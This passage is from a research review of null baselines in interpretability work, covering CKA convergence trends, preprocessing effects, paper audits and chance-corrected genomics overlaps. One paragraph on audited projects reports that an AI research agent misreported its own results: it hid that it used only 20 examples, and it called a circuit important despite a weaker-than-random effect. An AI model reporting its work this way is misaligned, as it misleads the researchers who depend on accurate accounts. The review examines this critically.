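Debiased CKA is a more direct test, because its average chance score is zero at every layer. Researchers can also avoid searching for the best layer pair by comparing layers at a depth they choose in advance. The table gives the trends Shi and colleagues found for the middle layers, the last layers and the best layer pair.

| Family | Calibrated CKA, middle | Calibrated CKA, last | Debiased CKA, middle | Debiased CKA, last | Debiased CKA, best pair |
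|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Pythia | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Debiased CKA rises with model size in all four families at both fixed depths. This is the strongest evidence against the view that global similarity stops rising once researchers correct for chance. When Shi and colleagues reduced every model to 128 principal components, the trend of CKA above chance in BLOOMZ changed by 0.00 in the middle layers and −0.07 in the last, so width doesn't explain the rise.

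For LLaMA-1, the trend in similarity depends on which layers are compared. With each increase in model size, its middle and last layers became more similar to those of all 17 image models, while the similarity of the best-matching pair of layers tended to fall. The Platonic hypothesis doesn't specify which layers should converge, so neither result can be dismissed.

These findings conflict with the debiased CKA result of Gröger and colleagues, in which the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Calibration should hardly affect a score that already averages zero by chance. With 1,024 inputs, shuffled debiased scores vary so little that the threshold should be a few hundredths at most, even after a search over many layers. Based on the conversion formula for CKA, the best debiased scores in BLOOMZ are probably around 0.25, and subtracting such a small threshold would barely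 change their order.

When Shi and colleagues computed the same correlation over 187 model pairs, it fell from 0.37 to 0.36. They used the same estimator and checked their implementation against the published code but could not explain the difference. Until someone explains it, the drop of 0.01 is weak evidence against global convergence.

Shi and colleagues' replication of the main result was also inconclusive. Over the 187 pairs, the correlation for ordinary CKA fell from 0.50 to 0.40 with calibration, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed at 0.51. The drop was therefore 0.10 larger for CKA (95 percent interval −0.02 to 0.24), whereas Gröger and colleagues had found a difference of 0.40. Gröger and colleagues included the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which Shi and colleagues left out, but it isn't clear that one model explains the gap.

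One of Shi and colleagues' own analyses favors the Aristotelian view. They varied the size of the image model instead of the language model and compared last layers, without searching over layers. Neighbor overlap rose with size (a trend of 0.71), while CKA above chance had a trend of −0.04. Global similarity may therefore rise with the size of language models but not image models.

### Preprocessing can flip the sign

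Researchers usually scale every input's activation vector to length one before comparing activations. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values first, and the results above use the same procedure. Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis of BLOOMZ's middle layers without clipping and subtracted the average shuffled score from every result.

| BLOOMZ, middle layers | Clipped and scaled | Scaled only |
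|---|---|---|
| Trend in CKA | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| Trend in neighbor overlap | 0.84 | −0.92 |
| CKA above chance | 0.113 to 0.130 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
| Neighbor overlap above chance | 0.034 to 0.041 | 0.018 to 0.024 |

Both columns use the same models, images and layers, but one shows convergence with size and the other shows divergence. Language models often have a few units with very large values. Without clipping, these units probably dominate the length and direction of every vector, so the scores mostly reflect those few units instead of the whole layer.

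Correcting for chance cannot settle whether the clipped or unclipped version is right, because both columns already include that correction. Clipping makes the comparison depend on more of the layer, which is a reason to prefer it for studying what the layer as a whole represents, but the network itself computes with the unclipped values. The result also weakens the contrast between local and global measures, because the trend in neighbor overlap, which calibration had barely changed, reversed along with the trend in CKA.

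Preprocessing also affects the best layer pair. Without clipping, raw CKA fell with model size in LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA (trends of −0.50 and −0.26), so there was no convergence in those families for calibration to remove.

### Why global convergence is still undecided

The small number of language models limits the evidence for every trend in this dispute. The analysis by Shi and colleagues includes three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models fall into rising order by chance one time in six, so no trend within either family can have a p-value below about 0.17. Comparing them with 17 image models doesn't help, because all 17 comparisons use the same three language models. Larger models also tend to be deeper and wider, and the largest LLaMA-1 model in the analysis was trained on more text than the smallest, so even a reliable trend would not show what caused it. Pythia is better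 suited to this question because all seven models were trained on the same data in the same order. It also has the most consistent rise in debiased CKA.

Even where similarity rises, the models remain far from sharing one representation. In BLOOMZ's middle layers, CKA above chance stayed between 0.113 and 0.130 while the models grew almost 13-fold. This small increase is consistent with the Platonic hypothesis, but also with similarity levelling off while most of the models' structure still differs.

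Gröger and colleagues suggest that networks might share neighbors but differ in distances because training stretches the distances differently in each network while keeping their order. Shi and colleagues tested a version of this by fitting the squared distances in one model to those in another. Rescaling and shifting all the distances removed most of the mismatch. Allowing any further stretch that kept their order removed at most about another 0.1 percent, and roughly a tenth of the mismatch remained even after a separate fit for each input. The order of the distances therefore also differs between image and language models.

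A different way to test the shared global structure is to use it for a task. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues in which an algorithm tried to match images with captions by rotating one model's representation onto the other's, without seeing any correct pairs. On average, it ranked 15 percent of the candidates ahead of the correct match, where guessing would give 50 percent. For CLIP, a model trained on matched images and captions, the figure was 0.06 percent. Debiased CKA predicted the algorithm's success better than neighbor overlap did, so the global similarity it measures is real and useful, but too coarse to identify individual images.

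## How often published papers report a null baseline

Nobody appears to have counted how many interpretability papers report a null baseline. Searches of arXiv found no audit of whether papers used a permutation null, a debiased estimator or a chance overlap, although a journal outside those searches may have published one. Researchers who write about the problem offer impressions rather than counts. For example, Han and Kim (2026) state in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* that genomics papers don't routinely report a chance value for two common scores, but give no figure.

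The closest audits examine other questions, such as whether a claim's wording fits the evidence or whether a paper reports error bars, so none of them shows how often papers report a null baseline. They do show how much such a count depends on who does the coding and how much of each paper they read.

### Wording, assumptions and error bars

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, coded 186 claims from 50 papers. They sorted both the method and the wording of each claim into three levels of causal evidence: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. A probe provides evidence only of association, while words such as "encodes" or "the circuit" count as the highest level. In 53.5 percent of claims (95 percent interval 44 to 63), the wording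 implied a higher level than the method supported. When they allowed for common phrases that authors may not mean literally, the figure fell to 47 percent.

The gap was widest for probes and other methods that only observe the network. These methods supported 36 of the claims, 23 of which used wording from the highest level.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding. Humans checked 43 claims from 12 papers, and 84 percent of those claims needed no correction. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, also coded every claim. Their agreement on the size of the gap was moderate (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and shared training data could have inflated that figure. The coding ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

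This scheme does not record whether a paper reports a null baseline. Papers that report a property as "decodable" pass and papers that say "encodes" fail, regardless of whether they ran controls such as shuffling the labels. Joshi and colleagues have not published their list of papers, but they plan to share the annotations on request, which would let other researchers code the same sample for baselines.

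Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for a section stating the assumptions under which a causal claim would follow from the evidence. Their main result is that none of 30 papers had one. However, the two human coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether such a section exists. A smaller audit of ten papers searched the main text and also found no dedicated section, but six papers discussed their assumptions in part.

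Lin and Liu chose their papers by hand to cover several methods, so neither result is an estimate of how common the practice is. Even in a random sample, finding zero out of ten papers would be compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent. The coders also had trouble agreeing on what counts as partial disclosure (Cohen's kappa was 0.26). Coders auditing baselines would have the same trouble with papers that mention "chance" without computing it.

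In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) went further and ran the code. They built an AI agent that checks mechanistic interpretability projects against yes-or-no criteria, and applied it to 10 published projects by humans and 20 projects by an AI research agent. One criterion asks whether the main results come with error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests. Six of the 10 human projects met it, and none of the 20 AI projects did.

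With only ten human projects, the 95 percent interval for the pass rate runs from 26 to 88 percent. A project can also pass by reporting only error bars, which don't reveal bias.

Two of the AI projects show problems that counting baselines would miss. In one, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that its code had used only the first 20 examples. A rerun on the full dataset gave 0.72. In the other, the agent compared its circuit with a random baseline. Removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, yet the agent claimed that the circuit was important.

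### How the counting method changes the count

Several groups have measured how often explainable AI papers include user studies, and their audits are a reason for caution about such counts. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus. They searched titles and abstracts for terms suggesting that people had evaluated the method, which left 253 papers. Three people scored each of these and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original set, contained a human study.

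The search terms were combinations such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" and "end-user feedback", but did not include "user study", which is probably the most common name for such work. The search would also have missed papers that describe their participants only in the main text. The 0.7 percent is therefore a lower limit.

Other audits found much higher rates of user evaluation. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers in which one in five evaluated its method with users. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 11 percent of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7 percent, but both estimates are higher. The samples differ, so the true rates may too, but a keyword search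 for null baselines would also miss papers, because authors might write "shuffled labels", "control task", "random features" or just "chance", and often only in an appendix.

Letting a language model read the full papers avoids the keyword problem but adds coding errors. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them. Suppose the model were wrong 12 percent of the time in both directions. If a share p of papers followed some practice, the measured share would be

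$$0.88\,p + 0.12\,(1-p) = 0.12 + 0.76\,p .$$

If no paper followed a practice, the model would then still mark 12 percent of papers as following it. That is more than the 11 percent reported for user studies and for formal definitions of explainability. The model probably makes fewer mistakes about user studies, which are easy to recognize, but 25 checks over 20 questions can't establish the error rate for any one question. If null baselines are rare, false positives could make up most of the count, so humans would have to check every paper that the model marks as having one.

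It takes a random sample of about 100 papers to estimate the reporting rate to within 10 percentage points, and nearly 400 to estimate it to within 5.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also found that 56 percent of papers claimed to test whether their explanations are faithful to the model. A paper can make that claim without comparing its result with chance. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 13 said they relied on sanity checks, a category that might include random baselines. Fifteen said not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem, and eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

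Papers sometimes also omit information that readers need to calculate a chance value. Thirteen of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number.

When researchers try many options and report the best, the baseline should account for the number of tries. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) recommends comparing the best language-model prompt with the best of equally many random guessers, which requires knowing how many prompts the researchers tried. The same problem arises when researchers choose the best layer for a probe. In a random sample of 20 papers from one 2023 conference, three reported the best accuracy over several prompts, and only one of those stated how often it had used the validation data. Readers could not have calculated the right baseline for the other two, though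 three papers are too few to estimate a rate.

### A recommended baseline that went missing

Researchers can know that a baseline matters and still leave it out. In *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86 percent used a single interpretability method and nearly half checked the results by eye. One author reviewed the extraction for 100 papers and agreed with 98 percent of it. But the search terms included "attention mechanism", so the sample may contain papers that use attention as a model component and don't seriously attempt interpretation.

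The items Zhou and colleagues extracted cover the choice of method, the type of validation, and reported successes and failures, but not comparisons with chance. In their guidelines, however, they recommend that researchers compare importance scores with random scores and consider shuffled DNA sequences as a control.

Their own experiment tested whether interpretability methods can find motifs, the short DNA patterns where particular proteins bind. For each sequence, they took the stretch of DNA that a method rated most important and measured how much of it overlapped with the known motif. As Han and Kim point out, they reported these overlaps without either control.

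Han and Kim calculated the missing value. If the motif has length L and the sequence has length N, a randomly placed stretch of the same length has an expected overlap of

$$\frac{L}{N-L+1} .$$

For 268 proteins and sequences of 512 bases, this ranges from 0.012 to 0.043. Motifs tend to lie near the middle of the sequence, so a method could do better simply by favoring the middle. Han and Kim therefore also estimated a chance value from the actual positions of the motifs. The table gives their results for the five proteins in the original experiment, with the overlap rescaled so that chance is zero and a perfect match is one.

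| Protein | Raw overlap | Chance overlap | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

Zhou and colleagues selected CTCF and MAX as easy cases and GATA1 as a hard one. Han and Kim conclude that correcting for chance overturns this grouping, because GATA1 has the second-highest corrected score. But GATA1 also has the second-highest raw score, and the correction lowers the top three scores by only 0.02 to 0.03 without changing their order.

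Differences between training runs were larger. GATA1's corrected score ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 across five runs, and its lowest score was below those of all three MAX runs.

The correction shows that the overlap for TBP and SP1 is no better than chance. This result also depends on the choice of baseline. Han and Kim read approximate scores for these two proteins off the original figure. The scores were about 1.4 times what random placement would give, but only 0.7 to 0.8 times the chance value that accounts for the motifs' positions.

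A missing baseline can also make agreement look too weak. Zhou and colleagues compared the 20 positions that different methods rated most important. The highest average Jaccard index for any pair of methods was 0.494, which they interpret as agreement on fewer than half of the positions. Two lists of 20 with that index share about 13 positions. Two random lists from a sequence of 512 bases would share fewer than one on average and have an index of about 0.02. Chance overlap would be higher if both methods tend to rate positions near the middle of the sequence highly, but this pair still agreed far more than the description suggests.

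Another common test masks the positions that a method rates as important and checks whether the model's prediction drops. For CTCF, the protein with the highest motif overlap, Han and Kim found that masking the 32 most important positions lowered the average prediction from 0.676 to 0.555. Masking 32 random positions lowered it further, to 0.401, so the drop to 0.555 doesn't show that the method found what the model relies on. A completely masked sequence still scored 0.596, above the cutoff for predicting that the protein binds, so the test could hardly have worked for this model.

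### Corrections that earlier similarity studies could have used

Papers on representational similarity have often needed a correction for finite-sample bias. Murphy and colleagues say that neuroscience data commonly have far more features than samples, and Tang and colleagues list three recent methods for identifying copied language models (REEF, CREF and AttnDiff) that all rely on CKA. Neither observation shows how often researchers applied the correction.

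Gröger and colleagues compare their calibration method with six earlier approaches, published between 2009 and 2025. Four correct the score for chance explicitly, and the other two do so partly or indirectly. None accounts for choosing the best of many layer pairs. The maxT procedure for doing so already existed, but researchers comparing representations had no ready-made version.

A 2024 paper that used ordinary CKA on 1,000 inputs overlooked a correction already in the literature on neural networks. If it also reported the best layer pair without adjusting for the search, it followed the usual practice of its time. An audit should count these omissions separately, because treating them as the same failure would make older papers look more careless than they were.

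### Baselines fixed before the results

Some recent papers decide in advance what a baseline result would mean for their claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match symbols, for example between two knowledge graphs, and gives rare features more weight. If a random dictionary with the same weighting did equally well, the features that the SAE learned would not be the reason for the success. The paper therefore registered a rule for its title. The title would stand if the SAE significantly beat the weighted random dictionary in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random dictionary came within noise of the SAE in at least eight, the paper would describe its contribution as the weighting instead.

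A rule like this prevents researchers from deciding after the fact that a baseline was too strict or didn't apply. Unlike a general promise to include controls, it also gives readers a definite result to look for.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also uses a carefully matched random baseline. It groups features by concept and tests whether exchanging them changes a model's answer, for instance from one state capital to another. The control uses random sets with the same number of features, drawn from the same layers under the same eligibility rules, so an advantage over these sets can't come from changing more features or choosing more influential layers. The largest test has 2,450 exchanges, but they all come from 50 places, so the effective sample is much smaller than 2,450.

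*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* requires a claim about a pretrained model of brain recordings to meet four conditions in order. First, the model must beat the best hand-designed features. Second, its advantage must exceed the statistical uncertainty, where the data allow such a test. Third, its published training data must not overlap with the test data. Fourth, it must beat a copy with random weights, and its probe must beat a probe trained on shuffled labels. The paper also names three datasets for which it has no result on one of its controls, so readers can tell missing controls from passed ones. It warns that some of its comparisons don't establish that two methods perform equally well.

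### When a missing baseline matters

A claim without a baseline is less well supported, but it may still be true. For example, most of the similarity between unrelated language models remained after debiasing. We can't use published re-analyses to estimate how many other claims would fail, because researchers tend to re-examine results that already look doubtful.

Readers can sometimes rule out chance on their own. A representation's effective dimension can't exceed its width, so the average chance value of CKA is at most

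$$\frac{\sqrt{d_1d_2}}{n-1} .$$

For two layers of width 768 and 50,000 inputs, the upper limit on chance CKA is 0.015, so a reported CKA of 0.6 would be far above chance even if the paper doesn't mention a permutation test. To guarantee a chance value below 0.05, researchers need about 20 inputs per dimension, or 82,000 inputs for layers of width 4,096. With only 1,024 inputs, the limit for such layers is above 1, the maximum possible CKA, so a reader would need the layers' effective dimensions rather than their widths.

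Readers can calculate the chance level of neighbor overlap from just the number of neighbors and the number of inputs. For a probe, they can usually make a rough check from the size and balance of the test set and the number of layers tried. For example, choosing the best of 40 layers can't explain an accuracy of 80 percent on 1,000 balanced test items, though leaked data or cues in the wording could.

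Omitting a null baseline is more serious when readers can't calculate it from the published numbers. The formula for random lists doesn't show whether the same attention heads appear for every behavior, and a high score for automated feature descriptions doesn't show that an untrained network would score almost as well. Both baselines require another experiment, which the original researchers already have the code and activations to run.

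*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for null baselines but exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses. For example, a researcher might scan thousands of features for one that seems to respond to deception, then test it on new data with proper controls. The scan itself doesn't need a null baseline, as long as the researcher doesn't present its best score as evidence.

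Comparing models without a baseline can also be safe if the chance value is the same for all of them, as it is for neighbor overlap with a fixed number of inputs and neighbors. The chance value for ordinary CKA usually changes with model size, so a claim that similarity rises with size needs a baseline for each model, even if every score is well above chance.
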